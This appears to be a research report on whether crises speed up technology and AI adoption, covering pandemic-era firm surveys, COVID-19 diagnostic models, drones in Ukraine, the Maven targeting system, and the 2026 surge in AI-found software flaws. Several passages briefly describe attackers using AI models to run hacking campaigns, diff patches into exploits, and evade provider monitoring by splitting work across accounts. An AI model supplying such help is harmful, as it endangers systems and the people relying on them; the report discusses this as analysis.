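The pandemic gave firms strong reasons to try new technology, because staff could not meet and customers stayed at home. *Firm-Level Technology Adoption in Times of Crisis* (Arntz, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey of 3,003 German firms, run from October 2021 to July 2022, to examine whether they did. The survey covered "frontier" technologies, meaning equipment that largely runs itself and connects to a firm's central computer system, such as cloud computing and robots with advanced sensors. About a quarter of the office investments involved some AI.

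The share of firms making their main investment in frontier office technology fell from just over 6 percent a year before the pandemic to 3.6 percent a year during it. For production technology, such as smart robots, the rate fell from 3 to 0.5 percent. These rates count only each firm's most important investment since 2016. When smaller purchases are included, about one firm in ten bought frontier office technology because of the pandemic. But the frontier share of a firm's office equipment rose by only 5 percentage points with these purchases, compared with 12.5 points with investments made before the pandemic.

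Arntz and colleagues calculated that the shortfall equals roughly 1.4 years of normal investment. Before the pandemic, investment raised the average frontier share of office equipment by about 0.9 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would have added 1.9 points over the 2.1 pandemic years in the survey, but it added only about 0.6, a shortfall of 1.3 points.

This is weaker causal evidence than the Indian study provides. Every German firm went through the pandemic, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and the estimate assumes that investment would otherwise have continued at its old pace. A useful check comes from a 2016 survey, taken before anyone could have foreseen the pandemic, in which several hundred of the firms described their plans. Those plans imply a slightly larger shortfall of 1.5 points.

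Firms also changed what they bought. Tools for remote work and online collaboration made up little more than a tenth of frontier office investments before the pandemic, but over half of those that firms made because of it. According to LISER (2024), a Luxembourg research institute that took part in the study, firms postponed or abandoned larger projects in particular. The smaller purchases helped. Firms that made them increased home-working by 21 points more than other firms did, and placed fewer employees on state-subsidised short hours. But they showed no sign of catching up, because their plans for the next five years were no more ambitious than those of firms that had not invested.

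### The value of waiting

Economists have a standard explanation for why firms postpone large projects in a crisis. Suppose a firm can buy a system for €100,000 that it could never resell. In calm times, it expects the system to bring in either €120,000 or €100,000, with equal chances. If it buys now, it gains €10,000 on average. If it waits a year to find out which, it gains €20,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, which also averages €10,000 but comes a year later. The firm therefore has no reason to wait.

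In a crisis, the same system might bring in €160,000 or €60,000, with equal probability. Buying now still gains the firm €10,000 on average. But if the firm waits to learn which amount the system will bring in, and buys only if it is €160,000, it gains €60,000 half the time, or €30,000 on average. The firm therefore does better by waiting, even though the system is no worse an investment than before.

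This applies mainly to purchases that are expensive and hard to undo. A firm that bought laptops in March 2020 risked little, because it could use them whatever happened to its sales. An Indian shopkeeper who joined the wallet risked even less. The theory therefore fits both the German shift towards cheap remote-work tools and the Indian surge, although Arntz and colleagues did not measure the effect of uncertainty separately. Lockdowns may also have made new equipment harder to install, but firms that the pandemic hit harder did not invest less than the others.

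### Why another German study found a push

Gathmann, Kagerl and colleagues (2023) concluded in *The Pandemic Push* that the pandemic accelerated the spread of technology among German firms. They surveyed 1,941 private establishments in February 2021 and found that about two in three had invested in digital technology in the first year of the pandemic. Three-quarters of those had done so because of the pandemic. That is about half of all firms, compared with the one in ten that Arntz and colleagues found for frontier office technology.

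The two surveys counted different things. Gathmann and colleagues asked about eight kinds of digital investment, including laptops, cameras, meeting software, faster internet and data protection. An office that bought ten webcams counts as an investor in their survey, but would be unlikely to count as one in a survey of frontier technology. They also had no comparable figure for an ordinary year, and many firms buy laptops every year. They partly made up for this by asking firms whether they would have invested anyway.

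Both findings can be true, because the pandemic quickly spread tools that already worked and that became more useful as colleagues and customers adopted them, but it slowed projects that would have changed how firms operate. The slowdown matters more to a forecaster who expects technology to reshape the economy, because most of the gains from a general-purpose technology come from changing how firms operate.

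### Recessions and automation

In theory, a recession could speed up automation because firms lose less income when they stop work to install machines. Suppose a factory must stop production for ten days to install machines that are worth $50,000 to it. In a boom, when the factory earns $10,000 a day, stopping costs $100,000, which is more than the machines are worth. In a recession, when it earns $3,000 a day, stopping costs only $30,000. But a recession also makes future sales uncertain and loans harder to get, so firms may prefer to wait.

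In the United States, recessions seem to have sped up automation. Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that essentially all job losses in routine occupations happen during downturns. Routine work follows set steps that a machine can carry out. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond gives the example of a cash machine that processes cheques, which replaces a clerk but creates work for a programmer. *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2013), NBER's summary of an earlier version of the study, adds that the lost jobs do not return after the recession.

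Job losses alone don't show when firms adopted the machines, though. A firm could install software in a good year and wait for a bad one to dismiss the people it replaced. Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, therefore examined the requirements in nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, as well as businesses' computer purchases. In cities hit hard by the 2007–09 recession, the share of advertisements requiring education and experience rose about 5 percentage points more than in cities hit less hard, and the share requiring computer or other cognitive skills rose 2 to 3 points more. Most of this difference lasted until at least the end of 2015, when most measures of the local job markets had recovered. Businesses in the hard-hit cities also bought more personal computers per employee, though by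 2014 this difference was no longer statistically significant.

A real change in how firms worked explains their higher requirements better than choosiness does, although some employers were probably being choosy as well. Other economists, using a version of the same data, argued that employers were merely being choosy while many skilled people were out of work. If so, employers should have lowered their requirements as jobs became easier to find, but Hershbein and Kahn found that firms that had raised requirements by 2010 kept 60 to 70 percent of the increase five years later. Firms that invested more in computers and other equipment also raised their requirements more.

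In Western Europe, the same recession had the opposite effect. Rabensteiner and Guschanski (2025), in *Do recessions accelerate routine-biased technological change in Western Europe?*, compared hard-hit industries with others across 15 countries. In the hard-hit industries, routine employment grew about 2 percentage points a year faster and investment fell, including in information technology. They attribute the contrast with the United States partly to labour law. Where dismissing staff is difficult and expensive even in a recession, a firm gains less from using the slump to replace people with machines. Consistent with this, routine jobs declined more sharply in European countries with looser labour rules. Those countries differ in other ways too, but the contrast shows that a recession does not have a fixed effect on automation.

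### A strike on the London Underground

A disruption can also change habits just by making people try something else. In February 2014, a two-day strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to compare commuters who had to change their route with those who could travel as usual. After the strike, most of the affected commuters went back to their old route, but about one in 20 kept the new one.

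Many of these commuters had probably been taking a slower route for years without knowing it. The Underground map straightens the lines and distorts distances, and people in areas where the distortion is greatest were more likely to change their route for good. The lasting effect came from what people learned, since nobody had to buy anything and a route does not get better when others use it.

About 19 in 20 of the affected commuters went back to their old routes, so a disruption may change little when the old way works well enough. Commuters could also judge a new route after one journey, whereas a factory cannot try out a new production line for two days.

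### When governments push

Firms and shoppers decide for themselves whether a crisis makes a technology worth adopting, but a government can decide to spread a technology and pay for it. Three well-known cases show what this can achieve.

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, and by 1941 scientists in Oxford had shown that it could fight infections in patients. They could make so little that they recovered the drug from patients' urine and reused it. That summer, two of the scientists took their work to the United States, where a government laboratory found that a by-product of maize processing greatly increased the yield. Companies also learned to grow the mould in deep tanks instead of shallow vessels. In 1943 the War Production Board, which ran the American war economy, took charge. It selected 21 companies, gave them priority for scarce building materials and controlled who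 received the drug. American output rose over 300-fold, from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945.

Wartime money and urgency multiplied penicillin production by a process that already worked on a small scale, but they did not produce a practical way to make the drug artificially, without mould. Hundreds of British and American chemists tried during the same years, and the first general method came only in 1957.

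France's nuclear programme followed the 1973 oil crisis, when the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. At the time, France made about two-fifths of its electricity from oil. In March 1974 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a large programme of reactors, and nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from under a tenth to about three-quarters by 1990. The state-owned utility, EDF, had switched to an American type of reactor before the crisis. It built many almost identical copies and borrowed heavily with state backing.

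In the United States, where that type of reactor came from, the same oil crisis helped persuade utilities to cancel their orders. Building a reactor it didn't need could ruin an American utility, so it had good reason to wait. The French state could accept that risk on behalf of its utility. France did build more nuclear capacity than it needed, and by the late 1980s it was exporting the surplus electricity.

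COVID-19 vaccines spread faster than either. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on December 2. The previous record for developing a vaccine, set with mumps in the 1960s, was about four years. Governments took over much of the financial risk. In July 2020 the American government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of the Pfizer vaccine if regulators authorised it. Manufacturers prepared to produce doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked. By the end of 2021, health services worldwide had given about nine billion doses.

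The vaccine also depended on earlier work. Scientists had spent decades on messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions into cells, and had studied related coronaviruses after outbreaks in 2003 and 2012. Urgency can achieve much less without such work. Scientists identified HIV in 1983 and, despite billions of dollars of research, still have no vaccine against it.

Use of the COVID-19 vaccines did not last as well as use of penicillin or French nuclear reactors. Fewer than a quarter of American adults took the updated vaccine in the winter of 2023–24. In August 2025 the American government, which had once paid to speed up the vaccines, cancelled about $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects. Vaccines also lack the complementarity that kept India's digital wallet growing, where each new user made the wallet more useful to others. When more people are immune, unvaccinated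 people are often safer, so they have less reason to get the vaccine.

These three programmes are famous because they succeeded, but others failed. After the second oil shock, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to help companies make fuel from coal and shale to replace imported oil. Its target was the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987. Oil prices then fell, the fuel could not compete, and Congress closed the corporation in 1986 with production far below the target.

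### What makes the rise last

The most consistent requirement is that the technology already works. Indian shops joined an app that existed before the shortage, and France built reactors of a type already running in other countries. The technology can be expensive or scarce, as penicillin was, but people must at least know how to make it. Local experience also helps, which is why Indian districts near established users gained more than remote ones.

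Something must also keep people using the technology after the emergency. For the Indian wallet, it was the growing number of other users. Such shared benefits are valuable because nobody has to keep paying for them, but other benefits can also sustain use. London commuters retained what they had learned about their routes, and France still had its reactors, which cost relatively little to run once EDF had built them. American synthetic fuel had no such advantage after oil became cheap.

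Funding matters most when the purchase is large and irreversible, but it does not remove the uncertainty that makes firms wait. The German government supported firms generously during the pandemic, so a lack of credit was probably not the main reason they cut back on frontier technology. The American order for vaccines addressed uncertainty more directly by guaranteeing a buyer if the product worked.

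How long a crisis must last to change what people do depends on how long they need to act. Two days were enough for a commuter to find a better route, and about three months were barely enough for Indian shopkeepers to change how they took payment. France's reactors took years to build, so the government had to stick to its decision after the first panic had passed.

The last condition is someone who can get many people to act together. The War Production Board organised rival companies to make the same drug. India's government unintentionally coordinated shopkeepers when it took cash away from everyone at once, which gave each of them reason to expect the others to switch too. German firms had working technology and financial support, but no one could tell them when their customers would return, and no one was responsible for getting them to invest at the same time.

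## Have emergencies already pushed AI into use?

Two wars and a surge in software flaws have led people to use AI and robots heavily. But doctors could rely on almost none of the hundreds of AI tools made for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, even though the pandemic had looked like a better opportunity for AI.

| Emergency | What spread | How fast | Did it work? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
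| COVID-19 pandemic | Models that diagnose the disease or predict its course | Dozens within 14 weeks | Very few did | Mostly not |
| War in Ukraine | Attack drones and supply robots | Robot missions tripled in seven months | Apparently, by the army's own figures | Still growing in late 2026 |
| War on Iran | Maven, a US targeting system | In use from the first day | It sped up targeting, but its part in a fatal error is in dispute | No sign of a retreat |
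| Software flaws in 2026 | AI that finds flaws and helps to fix them | Recorded flaws doubled in a year | Yes for finding them, less so for fixing them | Still growing |

### Reading scans in the pandemic

German firms postponed their larger technology projects in 2020, but AI researchers rushed to release theirs. Hospitals were short of laboratory tests for COVID-19, and software that recognised the disease on a chest X-ray or CT scan could have helped make up for the shortage. In *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reviewed 66 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting who would fall seriously ill. They had found all 66 by April 7, 14 weeks after the World Health Organization first heard of an unexplained pneumonia in China. They recommended none of the models and rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias, which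 means the models were probably less accurate than their makers reported.

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, looked only at models that read scans. Their search found 2,212 papers from the first nine months of 2020. Only 61 were both relevant and documented well enough for a full review (62 in the version published a year later), and none described a model fit for clinical use. Yet the reported results looked excellent, with accuracies of 88 to 99 percent for the better X-ray models.

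Much of the gap comes from the training images. Sixteen of the 61 papers took their comparison group from a public collection of pneumonia X-rays, and commonly failed to mention that those patients were children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were adults. A model can score almost perfectly on such images by learning that a small ribcage means "no COVID". In a clinic where 20 of 100 adult patients were infected, that model would label all 100 as infected.

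Anyone could upload images to other collections, with no proof that the patient had the disease. People then merged these collections and released them under new names, creating what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets". As a result, some researchers unknowingly tested their models on images already used to train them. When one group of scientists removed the lungs from the images, a model could still identify almost perfectly which collection an image came from, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 better than chance.

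The usual safeguard is to test a model on images from somewhere else, but 47 of the 61 papers did not do this. Even such a test may not be enough. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models built this way owed most of their performance to irrelevant clues, and that the same clues can also appear in another hospital's images.

Models that predicted how patients would fare did little better. In the final version of their review, Wynants and colleagues assessed 606 prognostic models or tests of them, and rated 545 at high risk of bias and 29 at low risk. The most common problem was too few patients. Researchers trained one model of severe illness in Chinese children on 105 patients, eight of whom were severely ill, and its perfect score came from testing it on those same 105. In the studies at low risk of bias, newly built models scored between 0.77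 and 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but models that researchers tested on new data scored only 0.56 to 0.78.

A handful of these tools performed adequately, and at least one was used to make a major decision. In February 2021 England's health service used QCovid, which estimates a person's risk of dying from Covid-19, to add up to 1.7 million people to its list of those most in need of protection. QCovid is a fairly conventional statistical model, and its makers could use the records of millions of patients because family doctors had been keeping them for years.

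Roberts and colleagues partly blame urgency, which led researchers to use whatever images they could get. The need also passed quickly. Laboratory tests became widely available after the summer of 2020, so Wynants and colleagues stopped reviewing diagnostic models. Both reviews document poor quality, but neither team counted how many hospitals tried the tools, and some poor models may have reached patients anyway.

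This history is weak evidence of what AI could do in a pandemic now. The 2020 models did one task each, and most of those whose training images Roberts and colleagues could count had learned from fewer than 2,000. A general-purpose model of 2026 can summarise new research or write software for a vaccine trial without such training, and nearly half of American workers already use one. But in the first weeks of a new disease there would again be few reliable scans from confirmed patients, and without them nobody could properly test even a very capable diagnostic tool.

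### Drones and robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says drones account for about 95 percent of battlefield strikes in the country (quoted in Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Fedorov made his name promoting drones, so he isn't a neutral source, but few observers doubt that they now dominate the fighting.

Drones do not necessarily use AI. In most attacks a pilot steers by video, and the other side tries to jam the radio link. Jamming is the main reason to add AI, because software that recognises the target can steer the last few hundred metres after the pilot has lost contact. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that this software raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If that is roughly right, an army could do the same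 damage with about a quarter of the drones.

Ground robots spread later. Ukraine's military recorded 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). From March onwards, missions grew by about 23 percent a month, enough to double every three and a half months. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* later put the year's total at over 203,000, also using the defence ministry's figures. Some of the rise may come from units recording missions more diligently.

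Ground robots spread in Ukraine because of drones. Once drones can hit anything that moves near the front, soldiers scatter and dig in. They then need more batteries, jamming equipment and building materials, and the drivers who bring these are easy targets. *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (Farr, 2026) draws on *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) and reports that in the units with the most robots, about 19 in 20 robot tasks are supply or evacuation. Armed robots, however, get most of the press coverage. Farr thinks other armies should invest in common standards, radio links and repair workshops before they buy armed robots, which is much the same lesson factory owners learned about electric motors.

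Ukraine also has too few soldiers. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line that machines increasingly hold. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30 percent. "Up to" makes that claim hard to test, and an army at war has reasons to report good news, but when a robot carries ammunition down an exposed road, a soldier clearly doesn't have to.

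Each side's progress forces the other to respond. Russia was early to use large numbers of drones controlled through a thin glass fibre, which jammers can't block, and in 2024 it set up a special unit, Rubikon, that hunts Ukrainian drone crews and supply vehicles. Each success makes it more dangerous for Ukraine to send a person where a machine could go. This resembles complementarity in adoption, except that the enemy's use makes the technology more worthwhile. It's unclear whether armies and civilians will keep these machines after the war, because the pressure that spread them would be gone but the factories and trained operators would remain.

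### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States entered its war with Iran on February 28, 2026, with an AI targeting system that it had been developing since 2017. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies, combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence and suggests targets. Its image-recognition software reportedly made targeting ten times faster, and language models reportedly made it another five times faster. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

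On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

Most of what we know about the causes of the strike comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which relied on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation. The officials listed over-reliance on AI for work that used to take analysts hours, but also outdated intelligence, old satellite images, and staff cuts that had gutted the office responsible for protecting civilians. The newsletter's headline, which mentions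 only AI, goes further than its contents.

People disagree about how much AI contributed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

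These statements are compatible. A system can recommend a school as a target because its data are old, and a person can then approve the recommendation. The important question is whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that a proper check of one target takes an analyst two hours. A thousand targets then need 2,000 hours, or 250 analysts for an eight-hour shift. With 50 analysts, each target gets 24 minutes. A human still approves every strike, but has only a fifth of the time needed to find out that a building has become a school. But analysts working from the same old records might have made the same mistake in 2003, without AI. Knowing how long anyone looked at the Minab target, and what they saw, would do much to settle the argument.

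The Pentagon has not released that information. It opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but a separate intelligence review was delayed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published them by late November.

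There is also no sign that the deaths made the military use less AI. In March, a Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, that the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Two months later, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to use their AI in operations. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that the number of Pentagon personnel who used commercial AI tools rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, about 43 percent of all personnel.

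That figure mostly measures access to office software, which the Pentagon had only begun to offer to everyone in December. The example its technology chief gave was a report to Congress that took five hours of work instead of 200. Rogelberg points out that nobody has shown the results to be any good. We therefore can't infer from the increase whether officers became more careful with Maven after Minab. It does show that the worst known failure in which military AI may have played a part did not turn the institution against the technology.

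### Twice as many software flaws

Computer security had a different kind of emergency in 2026, one that built up over months. The CVE list is a public catalogue of newly disclosed software flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by November 13, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Another count a day later was 97,664.

Most of these flaws had presumably existed for some time, and people now had tools that could find them. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what his company is seeing to AI-assisted searches. That is an expert's impression, because the catalogue does not record how each flaw was found. Anthropic's Glasswing programme, the best-known AI search, accounts for only 442 entries, about half a percent of the total. If Bressers is right, most of the increase comes from many researchers and companies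 that each found a few flaws.

Attackers use the same tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was changing the pace at which people find and exploit software flaws. Criminals seem to gain more from studying patches than from discovering new flaws. When a company publishes a patch, an attacker can have AI compare the old and new versions of the program to identify the flaw, then target anyone who has not yet installed the patch.

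Google counted 141 newly disclosed flaws that attackers had exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. The monthly average rose by about two-thirds. VulnCheck, which evidently counts more broadly, says attackers exploit a steady 1.4 percent of recorded flaws. At a constant share, the number of exploited flaws doubles if the total doubles.

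Defenders have responded with more AI. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security. Few organisations can fix flaws at that rate. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of the flaws its AI had found and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Only about 4 percent of the total was therefore fixed. The list may be out of date, and maintainers may reasonably leave minor flaws for later, but many maintainers are volunteers who now receive far more reports than they can read.

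A fix also helps only those who install it. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to rank flaws not just by severity score but also by whether attackers are using them, whether the affected machine is exposed, and how much the business depends on that machine. This advice implies that teams can't fix every flaw.

### Four days in October

The dangers of slow repair became obvious with PHP, a programming language that runs on an estimated 70 percent of websites. In autumn 2026 researchers used AI to find two flaws in it, together known as PHP2Shell, that had gone unnoticed for years. An attacker could use them to run commands on a web server without a password. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) gives their severity as 9.2 out of 10.

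The researchers followed the usual procedure of telling the maintainers privately and publishing nothing until a patch was ready, but details leaked. Security companies later traced the first attempted attacks to October 17, four days before the patches came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). That may be true, but some attackers tried to exploit the flaws before they were patched.

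PHP's maintainers released the patches on October 21, and attackers began trying to exploit the flaws on a large scale shortly afterwards. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, describes a worldwide rush to install the updates. Government agencies and media organisations took websites offline while installing them. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, stresses that this was a precaution, not evidence that they had been hacked. It also reports that AI helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks, helped defenders test the repairs, and may now make unpatched servers easier to target.

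Five days after the patches, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but no mass break-ins. So the emergency response seems to have worked, at least for maintained sites. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and their owners may never hear about a patch. By the time of that report, researchers had also disclosed another serious PHP flaw, which did not get an emergency patch (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*).

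### Rivals and inspectors

The uses of AI that lasted mostly involved an opponent. If a Ukrainian brigade stops using robots for a month to check how well they work, it loses drivers to Russian drones during that month. If a bank refuses to let AI help with its patches, criminals still use AI to study them. In 2020, a hospital could wait for better evidence about an X-ray model without giving an opponent an advantage, because the coronavirus did not adapt to the hospital's software.

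Rivalry can't be the whole explanation, though. AI was far better in 2026 than in 2020, so the pandemic tools might have failed however much competition there was. Hospitals also soon had a good substitute for AI in the laboratory test, while Ukraine can't quickly find more soldiers and nobody can read millions of lines of code by hand. Nor does rivalry fully explain the American case, since the United States used Maven even though Iran had nothing comparable, perhaps with China in mind. Rivalry seems to have more effect on how hard it is to stop using AI than on who starts.

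Checking of AI's output fell behind in the pandemic, in the war on Iran and in computer security, and more urgency would not fix the causes. Patients take weeks to recover or die, and a model's predictions can't be judged sooner. Volunteers who maintain free software don't get more free time when AI sends them more reports. The people who gain from speed are also often not the people harmed by mistakes. In the war on Iran, officers wanted a thousand targets in a day, while those harmed included families with children at the school in Minab.

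Outside checks worked best where the evidence was public. Roberts and colleagues could find the toddlers in the COVID-19 data without anyone's permission because the papers and many of the images were public. VulnCheck could count Anthropic's unfixed flaws because Anthropic keeps a public list. Maven has no similar public record, and nine months after the strike, the public still depended on leaks to learn what the system had recommended.

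## Could a calamity force rapid, transformative use of AI?

A calamity could probably force rapid use of AI in the field it hit hardest, as the war in Ukraine did. A change on the scale of the industrial revolution would take much more. If people blamed AI for the calamity, use of AI might fall. A single event could also raise use in hospitals while parliaments restricted it elsewhere.

### A simple rule for adoption

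A rough rule helps to separate these effects. An organisation adopts AI if:

benefit > cost + friction + perceived risk

Friction covers approvals, retraining and legal obstacles. Perceived risk is the harm that the people in charge expect, which may be far from the actual risk. The table uses invented numbers to apply the rule to an imaginary health authority that is considering using AI to sort patients' calls by urgency.

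| Situation | Benefit | Cost | Friction | Perceived risk | Balance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 100 | 60 | 30 | 30 | −20 | Does not adopt |
| Natural pandemic | 150 | 60 | 10 | 30 | +50 | Adopts |
| Pandemic that people blame on AI | 150 | 60 | 10 | 100 | −20 | Does not adopt |
| After the natural pandemic | 100 | 20 | 30 | 30 | +20 | Keeps the system |

In both pandemics, the benefit is higher because there are too few nurses to answer the phones, and friction is lower because officials waive the usual approvals. The two differ only in how much people fear AI. In either emergency, the authority adopts the system as long as the perceived risk stays below 80, so the blame has to be severe to outweigh the need. In the last row, the authority has already bought the system and pays only to run it, so it keeps a tool it would not have bought in normal times.

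The rule overlooks that a crisis can lower the expected benefit or make it so uncertain that waiting is wiser, which is why German firms postponed large projects during the pandemic. It also assumes a single decision-maker, but a hospital manager may want the system while a parliament bans it, and a ban makes friction effectively infinite.

### Why use might jump

The best argument that a crisis would speed up AI adoption is that the tools already exist. Officials would still have to find out whether general-purpose models worked for the task, but they would not have to wait for someone to build the software, as they did with scan-reading tools in 2020.

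Governments also suspend rules in emergencies. In March 2020 the American government waived restrictions that had largely limited Medicare payment for video appointments to rural patients. Remote visits under Medicare rose from less than a million in 2019 to more than 50 million in 2020. Video calls had worked for years, so friction such as these payment rules had been holding remote visits back. Regulators or insurers could remove much of the friction around medical AI in the same way, simply by changing their rules.

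Rivalry adds pressure if the calamity involves an opponent, as it has in Ukraine.

### Why it might fall, or hardly change

A disaster can discredit a whole technology, including the parts that had nothing to do with it. After Chernobyl, Italians turned against reactors of quite different designs. After an AI disaster, more people would be ready to blame AI than a few years ago, since half of American adults are now more concerned than excited about it. Opponents of data centres also already know how to organise petitions and block permits, and they could use that experience after a disaster.

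Still, many shocks pass without much effect in either direction. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but governments have since done surprisingly little cheap preparation for another pandemic, such as stockpiling masks and cleaning indoor air. People also get used to things. When police in various countries dropped tear gas from drones, the outrage stayed regional and brought no lasting response. An organisation's own timetable may matter too. If it takes 18 months to approve a purchase, it can't complete one during a three-month emergency.

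### What a warning shot would need

In 2026, researchers who support immediately halting the development of more capable AI asked what kind of event could lead to effective restraint. They listed eight conditions and applied most of them to several imagined disasters. The table summarizes their analysis of two of the disasters.

| Condition | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-assisted attack on power, water or fuel |
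|---|---|---|
| Likely: the event is plausible | Plausible, since safeguards against misuse are imperfect | Very plausible, since attacks without AI have already happened |
| Timely: restraint can still help | Doubtful, since governments may be too busy with the disease | Probably |
| Visceral: the event makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes, if services stop |
| Sudden: people experience a single moment | Yes | Less so if attacks worsen gradually |
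| Unexpected: it changes people's beliefs | Yes | Only if it is unusually severe or AI does something surprising |
| Attributed: people believe that AI caused it | Hard to establish | Fairly easy |
| Backlash: it turns people against further AI development | Weak | Weak, at least at first |
| Response available: a policy is ready, with advocates | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

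The pandemic case fails mainly because AI's role would be hard to prove. Scientists still disagree about the origins of COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza, and showing that AI had helped design a virus would be even harder. An AI company might find the incriminating conversation if it had kept its records, but a competent attacker would spread the work over several accounts or use an unmonitored model. Meanwhile, doctors and officials would be using AI to fight the disease. The obvious lesson for most governments would be to prepare better for pandemics, for example by using more AI to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

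In a cyberattack, people could more easily recognise the part AI played, but the natural response would again be to use more AI. In 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign. The company argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it crucial for defence. Companies and governments responded in much the same way to the 2026 surge in software flaws. If the attacker were a hostile state, people would probably direct their anger at that state.

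People remember the disruption to their own lives. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, did not reach the machinery that controls the pipeline, but the company stopped pumping as a precaution, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

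The researchers conclude that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response, so people who want restraint should not wait for one. That conclusion suits them, because they want governments to act now. Their prediction that pandemics and cyberattacks would lead to more AI is more persuasive, because it contradicts the hope that a disaster would win support for restraint.

A long list of conditions also makes almost any outcome look unlikely. If each of the eight had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be only about 6 percent. But the conditions are not independent, and some may not be necessary. New York paused permits for large data centres without any sudden event. The pause falls far short of the halt these researchers want, but it shows that restraint can build gradually, which they accept is possible.

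### When crises change the rules

Restraint as sweeping as a halt would require governments to act together. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible at present because the United States and China each want an advantage over the other, and companies know far more about their systems than regulators do. A crisis could briefly change that, because leaders can then overcome opposition that would normally stop them.

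They identify four factors that affect whether a crisis leads to effective rules. People must see the event as a shared threat, not an isolated failure. Someone must have the legitimate authority to decide quickly. Laws, forums or emergency procedures must already exist, since crises rarely create them. And enough of the powerful parties must have reason to keep the new rules after the panic.

These factors come from three cases. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at once, and experts broadly agreed on how the trouble spread. Central banks and finance ministries already had the powers to act. New rules on bank capital and a stronger international body to watch for risks followed. Poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them.

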